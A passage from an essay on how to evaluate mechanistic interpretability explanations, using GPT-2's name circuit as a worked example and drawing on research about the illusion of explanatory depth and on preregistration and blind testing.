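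The account may not meet the last condition, because it leaves out the blocks of ordinary neurons, which GPT-2 needs for the task. Taken literally, this condition would rule out nearly every published explanation of a language model, so it is probably better treated as a matter of degree.

The second stage compares valid explanations by their virtues. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important. Fruitfulness is how well an explanation predicts data that its authors did not have when they proposed it. The account of the name circuit predicts poorly for sentences that repeat both names. Simplicity is harder to judge, because the account has three parts if one counts steps, 26 if one counts heads, and 1,664 if one counts the channels inside the heads. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that researchers have not settled how to measure simplicity.

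An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would raise the score

log(accuracy) − complexity

Here accuracy is the probability that the explanation gives to the observed data. If the logarithm is to base 2, both terms are in bits. Suppose GPT-2 gets 89 out of 100 sentences right when both names are repeated. The three-step procedure crosses out both names, so at best it gives each a probability of one half, and its log accuracy is −100 bits. Adding the statement "in these sentences, GPT-2 is right 89% of the time" raises the log accuracy to about −50 bits. If the statement takes 20 bits to write down, the score improves by 30 bits overall, so the original account was easy to vary.

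This is the right verdict on the original account, but the formula also favors a patch that explains nothing. Its verdict also depends on the amount of data: with only ten sentences, the patch would gain about 5 bits and not be worth adding. The requirement for a causal chain rules the patch out. Nainani and colleagues offered a better amendment, extra connections they found that carry information about the second repeated name. We could not distinguish the two amendments by the virtues alone, so the validity conditions matter more than they may seem to.

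Ayonrinde and Jaburi also criticise research on circuits for explaining one task at a time and offering few general laws about which circuits a network will contain. This criticism applies slightly less to the name circuit than to most others, because Nainani and colleagues found that GPT-2 used all the same heads for the new sentences.

### Who should set the bar

How good an explanation has to be depends on its use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the examples of making crude interventions, guaranteeing a model's performance, and satisfying scientific curiosity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, finds that the field has split into six orientations, including pragmatic and ambitious ones, which make different trade-offs between completeness, resources required, and how widely a method applies. A single standard is unlikely to suit all of them. It makes sense for the people who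 will rely on an explanation to decide how accurate it must be before they see the results.

The people who come up with an explanation are poorly placed to judge whether it meets the required standard. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil showed that people overestimate how well they can explain things, a bias known as the illusion of explanatory depth. Rozenblit and Keil asked participants to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zips and can openers. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. By the end, they rated their understanding lower than they had at the start. The drop was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

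Expertise does not seem to stop people from overestimating their understanding. *The Curse of Expertise* (2016) reports that more educated people generally judged their ability to explain things accurately, but overestimated it for topics related to the subject they had studied most. It is uncertain how far this result extends to interpretability researchers, because the experiments did not test scientists defending their own published findings. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009), a philosophical paper, argues only that scientists should take seriously the possibility that they overestimate their understanding. Shiffrin and colleagues go further and claim that, most of the time, scientists believe they understand more than they do.

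Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, replies that all explanations are incomplete, and that scientists who treat their explanations as provisional need not be under an illusion of understanding. He recommends formal models and preregistration, the practice of recording a hypothesis and the planned test before collecting data. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledged that they had not preregistered their hypotheses, although doing so would take little effort for experiments on a network.

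Preregistration keeps researchers from adjusting their predictions afterwards, but they still choose which questions to ask. In CASP and in auditing games, other people choose the questions and hide the answers. Interpretability researchers could test ordinary explanations the same way. They would first write each explanation down in full, the step that led Rozenblit and Keil's participants to lower their ratings of their own understanding. Someone else would then choose new inputs and interventions, and a third person, given only the written explanation, would try to predict what the network does.
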